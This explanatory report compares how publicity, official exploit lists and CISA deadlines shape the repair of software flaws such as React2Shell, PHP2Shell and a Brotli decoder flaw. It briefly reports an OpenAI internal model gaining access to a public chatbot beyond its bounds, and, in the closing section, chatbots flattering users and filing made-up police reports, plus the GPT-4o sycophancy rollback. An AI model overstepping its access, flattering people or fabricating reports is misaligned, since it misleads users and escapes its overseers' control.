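Attacks on React2Shell seem to have started only after its announcement. Davidson privately reported the flaw to Meta on 29 November 2025, and the public advisories and fixes came out together on 3 December. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope*, monitored two blocks of unused internet addresses, known as a network telescope. Nobody has an ordinary reason to contact these addresses, so most traffic to them comes from people scanning the whole internet. The team saw no attempts to exploit React2Shell before the announcement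 and a rapid increase after it. A telescope would miss attacks aimed at particular victims, but the timing is good evidence that disclosure set off the mass attacks.

For many other flaws, attacks begin before any publicity. By late October 2026, attackers were known to have used roughly 1,600 of the flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. Mosk's figures imply that for a little over 40% of these, the first evidence of an attack dates from the day of publication or earlier. Publicity for such a flaw may attract more attackers, but it cannot alert the first ones, and it may be the first warning their victims get.

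Mosk also looked at 13 large American firms that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. The number of flaws they published rose by two thirds or more, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. But the number that attackers used within three months of publication stayed at about 6.5 a month. Mosk thinks attackers may have limited capacity and pick the flaws that promise the best return. The counts are small, so they rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise. If attackers do have to choose, headlines could influence their choice much as they influence a security team's, though Mosk did not measure publicity.

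All these timings depend on knowing when attacks began, which people rarely record. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, collected the earliest evidence of exploitation for 3,756 flaws. For 2,401 of them, the date was only the day a catalogue listed the flaw. CISA, for example, put 287 flaws on its KEV list on the day the list launched. In a first version of the data, 40% of the supposed attack dates were the dates when somebody published exploit code.

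This helps explain why published figures differ so much. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, the median time from disclosure to exploitation was 298 days when disclosure came first. They also cite Charrier and Weiner, who found an average of five days for 138 flaws that were disclosed in 2023 and used in attacks. VulnCheck's figure for early 2026 was 80 days. None of these numbers is a reliable deadline for a security team.

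### Pressure on vendors

Disclosure may still do more good than harm if it makes vendors write fixes sooner. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published security flaws. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance each day of releasing a fix for a secret flaw, disclosure would raise that to about 2.5% and cut the typical wait from 69 days to 27.

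That is a large effect, but the data come from the early 2000s, and the flaws made public before they had a fix were not chosen at random. A vendor may have hurried because many people already knew of the flaw, whether or not anyone published it. By 2014, according to Secunia, more than four fifths of flaws had a fix on the day they became public. Vendors now probably feel the pressure mostly before publication, because they expect the finder to publish eventually.

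Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC disclosed the flaw. This is one of the few hints about the effect of publicity itself, because CERT/CC was well known and its warnings were likely to reach more people. But CERT/CC also chose which flaws to announce and contacted vendors privately beforehand, so its wider audience may explain little of the difference.

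### Public flaws and famous flaws

Hardly any research separates the effect of making a flaw public from that of making it famous. There is a reasonable argument that fame mainly helps defenders. A busy administrator may learn a lot from a headline, while a professional attacker, who can follow every new CVE record and vendor update, learns little.

Publicity may also help attackers, because a famous flaw attracts researchers who want to show how it works, and attackers who could not have written their own exploit code can use what the researchers publish. Singh and colleagues report that exploit code and scanning tools for React2Shell were circulating shortly after its announcement. But as with the repair of Log4Shell, the events were too close together to show how much was due to fame.

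Exploit code now tends to appear within days of a flaw becoming public. Akhoundali and colleagues found that the median time from the publication of a CVE record to the first exploit on GitHub was 6 days in 2023 and 2024, and 1 day in 2025. Some exploits appeared before the record did. Patching is much slower. Nappa and colleagues found that it typically took 45 days to patch half of the vulnerable Windows computers.

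The fall from 6 days to 1 may be partly an artefact of the data ending in February 2026. Exploits that took several months to appear could be missing for flaws from late 2025, which would lower that year's median. Short delays are also not new. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study by Householder and colleagues in which the median time to a public exploit was only 2 days, although some exploits appeared so late that the average was 91 days.

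The median also describes only a small minority of flaws. About 2.5% of CVE records have an exploit repository on GitHub, so an attacker who waits for someone to post an exploit there will never get one for most flaws.

Neither study compared famous flaws with obscure ones. Flaws that outsiders named only after disclosure would be good test cases for whether names and headlines speed up attacks, as well as repairs. Until somebody studies them, both effects are plausible but unproven.

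### Log4Shell after the headlines

Attacks on a famous flaw can continue for years. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (2026), by the team that studied React2Shell, reports 704,407 connections that tried to exploit Log4Shell between 10 December 2021 and 31 October 2025. The team's telescope in India recorded them using 209 unused addresses, which accept connections and store what the other side sends. About 93% of the attempts contained instructions to run or download code, so most went beyond checking whether a server had the flaw.

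Attempts to exploit Log4Shell were most common in 2023, followed by 2025. There were far fewer in the last three weeks of 2021, when the flaw was constantly in the news. An earlier study by Hiesgen and colleagues, which used four network telescopes in Europe and the United States, found that attempts declined after early 2022. Measurements that ended then would have wrongly suggested that the attacks were dying out.

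The totals for later years are harder to interpret because a few addresses sent most of the traffic. In 2023, the telescope recorded roughly 400,000 attempts, and 95% of the traffic came from six addresses in Poland. In 2025, 24 addresses in Germany accounted for nearly 99%. One persistent attacker with a handful of servers could produce a peak like that, and a telescope elsewhere might not have recorded it.

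The number of different source addresses is a better guide to how many attackers were still interested. The telescope recorded 48 addresses on the first day and 5,404 over the whole period, with new ones appearing at a fairly steady pace. This suggests that interest in the flaw lasted, even if most of the traffic came from a few machines.

Defenders' efforts fade sooner than attackers'. Repair of Heartbleed among the top websites nearly stopped after two weeks, and Log4Shell returned to some networks as firms installed old copies of Log4j. Singh and colleagues cite a report from December 2023 that about 125,000 servers might still be vulnerable. Automated attacks take so little effort that even a small number of remaining targets probably makes them worthwhile. News coverage from December 2021 does little to protect a server set up two years later with an old component. To find such a server,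 a team needs an inventory of its software and a routine for checking it.

### A warning without details

A warning can also leave out the details that would help attackers. On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

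The statement gives more specific advice to defenders. It supports the government's call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Since the remedy is the same whichever algorithm is affected, an organisation can start work without knowing more. SerNet's advance notice of Badlock gave equally little detail, but no fix was available yet, so administrators could only wait and speculate.

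However, without more detail, an organisation that cannot replace all its cryptography at once does not know which systems to start with. Outsiders also have to take assessments of the danger on trust, and the official ones did not agree. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two American notices from 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat.

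Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. The joint statement from OpenAI and Anthropic was partly an attempt to calm people. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took it as a strong sign that no collapse of cryptography was imminent, but noted that the companies still recommended a faster switch. Bitcoin's position remained unclear because the companies did not say whether the widely used kind of cryptography behind its signatures was affected. Its price rose about 3% after the statement and lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief.

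Attackers now also know that such weaknesses exist and that AI models can help find them, which makes a search look more worthwhile. The companies point out that American labs are not the only ones doing research. It is unclear from the statement whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, others may well find them before long, and withholding the details will give defenders only limited time.

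Anthropic and OpenAI have both brought forward their own switch to the newer standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, and they plan to move critical systems earlier. This is a big change of priorities, but it is weak evidence that warnings without details work, because both companies know the details. A better test will be whether organisations that have seen only the public statements bring their plans forward too.

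## What happens to serious flaws that get little attention?

According to Between The Hacks, so many serious flaws became public in October 2026 that headlines called the month a "Black October" for the internet. The best known were PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the PHP programming language, and the flaw in Google's Brotli decoder. Both had a severity score of 9.2 and became famous within days of their announcement. Before that, most defenders did not know there was anything to fix.

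### PHP2Shell

Many websites use PHP to generate their pages. PHP2Shell is the nickname for flaws that let an attacker without an account run code on some servers that use PHP. Amazon's decoy servers received the first known attempts to exploit them on 17 October, according to Between The Hacks. PHP's developers released a fix on 21 October, the day the flaws got their CVE numbers and became widely known by their nickname. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass attacks began shortly afterwards.

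So for four days attackers were trying out flaws that had no fix and no public number. The quiet period may have been much longer. According to a headline in Security NEXT, somebody noticed signs of the PHP problem in 2024, but fixing it proved difficult. Whoever noticed those signs may not have known that an attacker could use the problem to take over a server, so the headline doesn't show that anyone ignored a known emergency for two years.

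Publicity did not protect everyone after 21 October either. On 25 October, the Israeli security company Dream observed a suspected China-linked attacker using PHP2Shell against firewalls, the devices that control traffic into a network. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), the attacker started with about 19,000 firewalls whose management pages were reachable from the internet, about 5,000 of which revealed their software version. The attacker narrowed these to 240 targets by selecting four countries and newer releases with a particular version of PHP. It took full control of 25 machines, three of them in an environment affiliated with the US government.

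The owners of those firewalls may well have read about PHP2Shell without realising that it affected them. The news was about websites, and few people think of firewalls as running PHP. Even owners who knew would normally have had to wait for the maker to supply an update.

The attacker needed a second flaw. Fragnesia, a Linux kernel flaw that became public in May, lets someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. Because it requires that access and had a severity score of 7.8, it would have ranked well below PHP2Shell on most lists in October. Like PHP2Shell, Fragnesia had a catchy name, but the firewalls were still vulnerable to it five months after it became public.

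### The Brotli correction that nobody labelled

The Brotli flaw went unnoticed for longer. According to EconoTimes' *Brotli Flaw Leaves Bundled Software Exposed Until Fixes Ship* (2026), OpenAI said the underlying code had been fixed in February, but nobody had identified the problem as a security flaw at the time. OpenNET's *Критическая уязвимость в декодировщике Brotli* (2026) also dates the change to February and links to it in Google's public code. Broccoli2Shell lists the same change first among those that make up the fix.

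The fix's importance was easy to miss. Brotli data comes in blocks, and the decoder sometimes has to switch from one type of block to another. The function that handled a switch could report only success or failure, so it couldn't distinguish data that hadn't fully arrived from data that was invalid. The decoder treated every failure as the first kind and waited for more data. If an attacker's data contained an impossible switch, the decoder kept adding bytes to a buffer with room for eight, and wrote past its end into neighbouring memory. The fix gives invalid data its own error code. A programmer who wasn't thinking about attackers would take this for an improvement in how the decoder rejects broken files.

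Correcting the code did not protect anyone who used the released versions. Brotli 1.2.0, released on 27 October 2025, has the flaw, and the next version, 1.2.1, did not come out until October 2026, so even people who kept their software up to date got the faulty decoder. In March 2026, for example, Volk (2026) proposed in *[meta-oe] brotli* that a collection of software for Linux-based devices move from Brotli 1.1.0 to 1.2.0. The update was sensible, but both versions were vulnerable.

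A less serious Brotli flaw got very different treatment in the same month as the quiet correction. CVE-2025-6176 lets an attacker exhaust a machine's resources with specially made data, but not read its memory or run code on it. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:2401* (2026) delivered a fix on 11 February, and *CLSA-2026:1770911059* (2026), from TuxCare, a company that maintains old Linux versions, followed a day later. Both companies added the fix to older versions of Brotli instead of waiting for their customers to move to a new one. Companies that work this way have to pick out the changes that matter for security from all the others. The easiest way to recognise them is by a CVE number, which the correction for the more serious flaw lacked.

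Node.js contains its own copy of Brotli and also kept shipping the flaw. Node.js' *Tuesday, March 24, 2026 Security Releases* (2026) lists an update to a component called undici, made because of publicly known flaws in it, but no update to Brotli. The project published more security releases in June and planned others for late July, but its first versions with a repaired decoder came out in October. The Node.js developers probably did not know that the February change mattered, since there is no sign that any of them considered it and turned it down.

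Sources differ on when OpenAI found the flaw. OpenNET and BagheeraAltered's newsletter *Brotli’s “harmless” bug just became an RCE affecting half the internet* (2026) say it was in February. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Review Finds Brotli Flaw With CVSS v4.0 Score of 9.2* (2026) reports that the flaw came to light in a security review that followed a 20 September incident, in which one of OpenAI's internal models gained limited access to a public chatbot. Both may be true, if OpenAI noticed a bug in February and discovered in the autumn that an attacker could use it. In that case, the eight-month delay came from a wrong guess about what kind of bug it was, rather than from anyone ignoring a known emergency.

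The Brotli flaw got attention quickly once it had a label. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) brought it into the general news on 23 October. On 24 October, Microsoft's .NET was still on Broccoli2Shell's list of software with an unrepaired copy of the decoder. Microsoft released an unscheduled update the next day, a Sunday. By 26 October, Kovacs (2026) had reported fixes from Microsoft, Node.js and the maintainers of the Python packages in *Node2Shell*. These maintainers did in less than a week what nobody had done since February. The nickname may have contributed little, because the new versions, the CVE number and the severity score all appeared at about the same time.

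The flaw is not known to have caused harm in the months before it was announced. ELLIO's *Node2Shell (CVE-2026-111497) aka HTTP2Shell and Broccoli2Shell* (2026) reports scanning after the announcement, followed by the first real attacks. However, attacks in the spring would have been hard to spot because nobody was looking for them. Anyone who had understood the February change could have attacked Node.js programs that decompressed Brotli data from outsiders, and no Node.js update was available to fix the flaw.

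One way to avoid quiet corrections is to assume that almost any bug might matter for security, as the Linux kernel team does when it assigns CVE numbers. Under such a rule, the Brotli correction would probably have had a number in February. But the rule also produces a great many entries for harmless bugs, which makes the important ones harder to find. A team that reads a thousand kernel entries to find ten dangerous flaws isn't obviously better off than one that never hears of the Brotli correction.

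### Rejected numbers, obscure components and old software

A flaw can also be hard to find even when it has a CVE number. CVE-2024-21683, the flaw mentioned in Black Basta's leaked chats, was marked "rejected" until March 2025. Before then, a team that imported only valid CVE records would not have had it in its queue and would have had no reason to suspect a gap.

Other flaws go unnoticed because they are in components that few people think about. OpenSourceMalware calls Brotli a super popular compression algorithm "you haven't heard of", and OpenNET's list of affected software includes image viewers and the firmware that starts a computer. Publicity only partly solves this problem. CERT-SE's *Kritisk sårbarhet i Google Brotli* (2026) told Swedish organisations on 28 October to update promptly. The Brotli flaw was already on the KEV list of attacked flaws by then, but CERT-SE's automatic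 service for notifying organisations about vulnerable systems did not yet cover it.

A more extreme case came to light the same month. Browsers trust a website's certificate because a company they trust has signed it with a secret key, which should be an enormous random number. Kershaw reports that one such key belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate company, was the number 4. Seven others were also tiny, none higher than 237. Anyone could have worked them out from the public certificates by trying small numbers, and could then have made a convincing certificate for any website. This had been possible since April 2025, about 18 months before a researcher reported it.

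Once browser makers knew, Chrome blocked the certificates within two hours and Mozilla in under three. Nobody seems to have used the keys to make false certificates that browsers would have accepted. The quick response did not depend on headlines, because the researcher sent proof directly to the few organisations that could block the certificates for almost everyone who uses a browser. Other programs, for which there is no short list of people to contact, often don't check whether a certificate is still valid and may go on trusting these keys for years.

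Old software has a similar problem. Node.js' *June 2026 security releases* (2026) warns that versions past the end of their support are "always affected" when the project publishes security fixes. So even if no warning mentions a security team's old version, the team can't assume that version is safe. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. Their owners might hear about PHP2Shell, but to get the fix they may first have to move to a newer version and check that their website still works on it. That takes far longer than an ordinary update, so a team short of time is likely to keep putting it off.

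### A queue with invented numbers

How much does it cost to fix famous flaws first? Suppose a team has 100 flaws to deal with and can repair 10 of them this month. All repairs take equally long, and a successful attack on any of the flaws would cost the firm $100,000. The expected loss from a flaw is that cost multiplied by the chance of a successful attack this month. All the numbers here are invented:

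| Type of flaw | Number | Chance of attack | Expected loss per flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and dangerous | 4 | 10% | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Famous, little danger | 6 | 0.2% | $200 | $1,200 |
| Obscure and dangerous | 6 | 4% | $4,000 | $24,000 |
| Obscure, little danger | 84 | 0.05% | $50 | $4,200 |

Fixing the ten famous flaws removes $41,200 of the $69,400 total expected loss, leaving $28,200. Fixing the ten flaws with the highest expected loss removes $64,000, leaving $5,400. Both methods fix the four flaws that are famous and dangerous, so the $22,800 difference comes from the other six repairs, which remove $1,200 under the first method and $24,000 under the second.

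In this example, choosing flaws by publicity still works much better than choosing at random. Fixing ten randomly chosen flaws would remove only $6,940 on average. The studies of tweets and GitHub found roughly the same pattern.

The risk from the obscure flaws grows if the team neglects them every month. Suppose ten new famous flaws arrive each month and the team always fixes those, so it never fixes the six obscure and dangerous ones. If each of the six has a 4% chance of being attacked each month, the chance that none is attacked in a year is 0.96 to the power of 72, or about 5%. The firm therefore has about a 95% chance of suffering at least one attack through a flaw that it knew about and could have fixed in the first month.

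The two methods give equally good results if the ten most famous flaws are also the ten most dangerous, in any order, because the team will fix all ten. A team that could fix only four flaws would also do equally well with either method if the four famous and dangerous flaws were the best known of all.

Publicity can also make the methods agree by attracting attackers. If headlines raised the chance of attack on each of the six famous but less dangerous flaws from 0.2% to 4%, each would have an expected loss of $4,000, the same as each obscure, dangerous flaw. Fixing the famous flaws first would then be as good as any other choice, but the firm's total expected loss would have risen to $92,200.

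The example overstates the disadvantage of following publicity, because it assumes that the team knows each flaw's chance of attack. In practice, the team would have to find the six dangerous flaws among 90 obscure ones. If it picked six of the 90 at random, it would remove $1,880 of expected loss on average, only $680 more than if it fixed six famous flaws that pose little danger. Nearly all the advantage of ranking by expected loss therefore comes from good information, such as EPSS estimates or the KEV list. Even a perfect ranking covers only the flaws that the team has heard of, so in the summer of 2026 its list of 100 would not have included the Brotli flaw.

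### Displaced work and alarm fatigue

A famous flaw can also reduce the number of repairs a team makes. If the team in the example ranks flaws by expected loss but spends the time needed for one repair answering customers' questions about a famous flaw, it leaves one obscure and dangerous flaw unfixed, and its expected loss rises by $4,000. This displaced work differs from alarm fatigue, in which people react more slowly to a warning because too many earlier ones turned out not to matter to them.

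Kershaw reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October 2026 monthly update, after nearly 1,000 in September, which was already about ten times the usual number. Attackers were known to be using only one of the 1,400, a Windows Shell flaw with no famous nickname. Installing the whole update fixed that flaw too, but teams had to test the update first, in the same weeks that PHP2Shell and Brotli were in the news. Kershaw suggests starting with the flaws on the KEV list, to which CISA had added only 26 Microsoft flaws so far that year.

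Between The Hacks gives an example of how warnings create unnecessary work. Broadcom published a notice about several flaws in its VMware products, which firms use to run many virtual computers on one machine. It rated the notice "critical" because some of the flaws had severity scores as high as 9.8, but the notice also covered a logging flaw in one product that scored 2.7. Broadcom had no information that anyone was exploiting any of the flaws. If a scanning tool gives every flaw the rating of the whole notice, the logging flaw enters the security team's queue as an emergency.

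This shows how teams could end up with too many emergencies, but not how often they do or what they neglect as a result. The article is an opinion piece. Like Shah's complaint about that autumn, it has no data on how quickly teams responded.

There is slightly better evidence that publicized flaws take time away from other repairs. In Tenable's small set of interviews, some security teams said that the panic over Meltdown and Spectre had disrupted their regular patching, but nobody measured how many repairs came late. The study of Java projects after Log4Shell suggests the opposite, because developers closed proposed changes of every kind faster after the disclosure than before. Perhaps a scare makes people work harder for a few weeks. But these were open-source developers reviewing code, and a security team that has to restart a bank's servers at night may be less able to speed up.

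Researchers could measure alarm fatigue by checking whether teams take longer to install the same kind of fix after a month with many alarms than after a quiet month. They would have to account for workload, which is usually higher when there are more alarms. For example, if teams were slow to install fixes in November 2026, they may have stopped believing the warnings, or they may still have been testing Microsoft's 1,400 fixes from October.

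## Can official lists and deadlines steer repair better than publicity?

A serious flaw that nobody has heard of is more likely to get fixed if somebody with authority orders the fix. In the United States, CISA orders federal civilian agencies to fix the exploited flaws on its KEV list by set deadlines. A flaw doesn't need a name or press coverage to get on the list, although the list and the news influence each other.

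### How a flaw gets on the list

CISA set up the list in November 2021 through *BOD 22-01*, a binding operational directive that federal civilian agencies must follow. A flaw is listed only if it has a CVE number, CISA has reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor. According to *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), a failed attack counts as evidence, but a proof of concept or a scan for vulnerable machines does not.

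Most of the evidence comes from security companies, researchers and other governments. CISA's analysts also search public sources every day. When a news outlet reports attacks, they check the report's wording and original sources, and leave the flaw off the list if they have any doubt. CISA says it adds a flaw within 24 hours of getting the evidence. It removes a flaw only if the vendor's update does more harm than the flaw, and puts it back once the vendor has corrected the update. A reliable report of an old attack is enough to add a flaw, so a new entry doesn't always mean that attacks are happening now.

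### From two weeks to three days

By default, BOD 22-01 gave agencies two weeks to fix a listed flaw numbered in 2021 or later, and six months to fix an older one. CISA could change these limits, and Edwards found that from spring 2022 it mostly gave agencies three weeks. CISA granted no waivers, and an agency that could not fix a machine in time had to remove it from the network or isolate it. But agencies that missed a deadline faced no penalty, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

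On 10 June 2026, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaced these rules with its four questions about public exposure, KEV status, automation and control. ExecutiveGov reports that the new directive also revoked BOD 19-02, which covered high- and critical-severity flaws on internet-facing systems. Severity scores therefore no longer determine any of these deadlines.

CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* gives the deadline for each combination of answers:

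| Machine publicly reachable? | Attack can be automated? | Control gained | Deadline if on the KEV list | Deadline if not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus check | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus check | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus check | 60 days |
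| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

The "check" is a search for signs that an intruder has already got in. In *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), IANS Research expects this to mean mostly searching logs for known traces of an attack. It also notes that the deadlines are in calendar days, so a three-day deadline can fall entirely over a long weekend.

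Being on the KEV list shortens a flaw's deadline in every row except the top one, where it adds the check. The deadline drops most, from 60 days to 3, for an internal machine that an automated attack could take over completely. Unlike BOD 22-01, the new directive also sets deadlines for many flaws that are not on the list. Because one of the questions is about the machine, the same unlisted flaw can be due in 3 days on a public web server and in 60 on an internal one. A team can therefore use the deadlines to decide which of its machines to fix first, which it cannot do from a headline about the flaw.

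Agencies must meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein that calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". CISA was already giving agencies three days for some new entries in November.

CISA hopes that agencies will find the time by postponing less urgent work. At one large agency CISA analysed, 1% of flaws were due within three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's KEV section, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can keep to them. The figures from one agency can't show whether postponing work will free enough time, particularly as CISA collected them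 before the surge in flaws that autumn.

Agencies also need answers to the four questions. CISA says it publishes the three answers that concern the flaw itself for every CVE number. But Garrity found in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that only 45.8% of CVE records had CISA's ratings for automation and control. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells the missing ratings, and many of the unrated flaws are probably old. But when an unrated flaw matters to an agency, its staff have to work out the answers themselves or buy them.

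### Do listed flaws get fixed sooner?

In Edwards's Bitsight study, organisations fixed listed flaws about 3.5 times as fast as others. Part of this gap reflects severity, since nearly 60% of the listed flaws had critical severity scores, compared with about 30% of the others. Among critical flaws, organisations fixed listed ones 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones. The ratio was 1.8 for high-severity flaws, and there was almost no difference for medium-severity flaws.

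These figures do not show that the list caused the faster repairs, because organisations might have been reacting to the attacks or to news of them. Organisations fixed listed flaws used in ransomware attacks about 2.5 times as fast as other listed flaws, so something besides the listing affects how quickly they act.

Comparing federal agencies with other organisations is more useful, because everyone could read the same list and headlines but only the agencies had to meet the deadlines. On average, the agencies fixed 63% more of the listed flaws on time, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, the agencies fixed 53.6% on time and everyone else fixed 34.2%. These differences are fairly large given that the agencies faced no penalty for being late.

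Still, nobody assigned organisations to the two groups at random. Federal agencies may fix all flaws faster, perhaps because CISA scans their systems and other directives apply to them. Comparing how quickly the two groups fix unlisted flaws would help test this. Bitsight's data also cover only internet-facing systems, and the study includes only about a fifth of the list.

BOD 22-01 allows a better test of the effect of deadlines. Agencies had six months to fix a listed flaw if it was given a CVE number in December 2020, but only two weeks if it was given one in January 2021. Two such flaws are about the same age, and if CISA listed them on the same day, the listing probably brought them similar attention. If agencies fixed the newer flaw much sooner and other organisations did not, the deadline would be the most likely explanation. The main difficulty would be finding enough flaws so close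 to the cut-off.

Neither fame nor a deadline guarantees a repair. Heartbleed is on CISA's list, but in Bitsight's data owners fixed it by the deadline in only 0.44% of cases. They fixed BlueKeep, another named flaw, on time in more than 60% of cases. Most owners who were ever going to fix Heartbleed had presumably done so years before CISA listed it. Edwards thinks the machines that still have it may never be repaired.

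### Verizon's figures for 2025

The 2026 edition of an annual data breach study by the telecoms company Verizon found that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to full repair rose from 32 to 43 days. These figures cover more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. Organisations may have started to ignore the list, or they may have had too much to fix.

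The second explanation fits better. Verizon also found that the median organisation had 16 listed flaws to deal with in 2025, up from 11. Since 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 are both about 4.2, a typical organisation may have fully repaired about four listed flaws in both years. The calculation is rough because it combines a median with a percentage for all organisations combined, but it suggests that the rate fell because the number of flaws grew while the number of repairs held steady.

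More detailed data from Qualys, which contributed to Verizon's study, also point to the workload. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, counts one flaw on a thousand machines as a thousand cases. Cases involving listed flaws rose by 78% in a year, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 27% of cases were still open in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Qualys's customers therefore closed nearly 60% more cases within four weeks in 2025 than in 2024 (about 343 million, up from 216 million), but a larger share stayed open.

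The median time to close a case stayed at 9 days. This is much shorter than Verizon's 43 days, probably because Verizon counts a flaw as fully repaired only when an organisation has dealt with all its affected machines.

Some of the growth may reflect Qualys scanning more machines, in which case the workload for each team grew less than 78%. Abbasi concludes that no investment in staff or tools for manual repair can close the gap, and recommends automated repair, which Qualys sells. The data show that the extra work people did was not enough, but they don't show that a team with twice the staff would also have fallen short.

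None of these figures measures how well the list guides people's choices. That would require comparing how quickly listed and unlisted flaws were repaired over the same two years. If repairs of unlisted flaws slowed more than repairs of listed ones, the list was probably still helping overloaded teams choose what to fix first. The figures also predate the flood of flaws in 2026 and the new directive.

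### Late, incomplete and in the news

CISA can list a flaw only after an attack, which is too late for the first victims, and only once the flaw has a CVE number and a remedy. It could not have listed PHP2Shell during the four days when attackers were already trying it, because there was no number or fix yet. The Brotli flaw had no number for eight months after Google quietly fixed it. Wiley Rein's alert points out that CISA's guidance does not cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch.

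Some teams fix flaws before CISA lists them. Qualys's customers did this in 63.7 million cases in 2025, 30% more than the year before. But because the total number of cases grew faster, the share fixed early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

The new deadlines for unlisted flaws should reduce the harm from late listings. Microsoft fixed the Windows flaw CVE-2026-33824 in April 2026, but CISA did not list it until August. If the new rules had applied from the day of the fix, agencies would have had at most 60 days to repair any machine that outsiders could reach, so the repairs would have been due in June, two months before the listing.

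The list is also far from complete. In February 2026 it had about a third as many flaws as VulnCheck's. Edwards suspects that CISA leaves out flaws that are unlikely to affect federal agencies, such as one in the game Minecraft. A company whose software is rare in government therefore gets less help from the list.

Publicity affects the list, because CISA's analysts find some of their evidence in news reports. The list also creates publicity. When the Brotli flaw became known in Japan, for instance, a news headline there included the US government's confirmation of attacks. For a private company with no legal deadline, a new entry works much like any other prominent warning: it informs the security team and gives customers a reason to ask questions. But the entry concerns a flaw that attackers have used, whereas fewer than half of the flaws that were most popular on GitHub were known to have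 been exploited.

The line between organisations with and without deadlines is also becoming less clear. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that assesses cloud services, has made matching rules mandatory from 7 December. Inside Privacy expects that contractors may find the requirements in their contracts, and IANS Research expects parts of them in insurance policies. This could speed up repairs at many more organisations, but it will make it harder for researchers to find a comparison group without deadlines.

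### Red Hat's guidance on famous flaws

A vendor can also make use of a flaw's fame without letting fame determine what gets fixed first. Red Hat started its Customer Security Awareness programme in 2017, a year after Badlock. When a high-profile flaw affects its products, Red Hat calmly explains the technical details, provides detection tools and tells customers what to do. It also rates all flaws for severity, whether or not they are famous.

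The company doesn't produce extra material for every flaw with a name. It found many named flaws in 2020 but judged that only two merited it. Christopher Robinson, who argued on Red Hat's behalf that names do not speed up fixes, accepted that the names "Spectre" and "Meltdown" had made conversations easier and quickly introduced people to the basic ideas. That helped when researchers later found similar flaws.

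Red Hat's guidance can spare thousands of customers from each investigating the same flaw. When an executive asks about a headline, a security team can run the detection tool and answer from Red Hat's explanation. If the company is not affected, the team can return to its existing queue.

Red Hat has not published data on whether customers who follow the guidance repair flaws in a better order. It also has an interest in sounding calm about flaws in its own products, so customers may want to compare its advice with the KEV list or other evidence of attacks. Because the programme is for high-profile flaws, customers have to rely on severity ratings to notice serious flaws that never make the news.

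## Are AI safety failures fixed in order of publicity?

A chatbot can cause harm even when its software runs as the programmers wrote it. If it flatters people who need to hear that they are wrong, or sends a made-up report to the police, the cause is usually what the model learned in training, or the instructions and tools that people gave it. Most such failures have no CVE number, no agreed severity score and no equivalent of the KEV list, so developers have less information besides publicity to help them set priorities than security teams do. This is a reason to expect publicity to matter more for AI systems than for ordinary software. The evidence is a handful of cases. Developers acted only after an outcry in some of them, and before outsiders had heard of the problem in others.

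### Repairing a model

Many people use AI models over the internet, on computers that the developer controls. When the developer changes such a hosted model, it changes for every user. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollback took about 24 hours, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A fix for ordinary software often takes weeks to reach even half of the affected machines. Because users of a hosted model have nothing to install, publicity can affect only the order in which the developer fixes problems.

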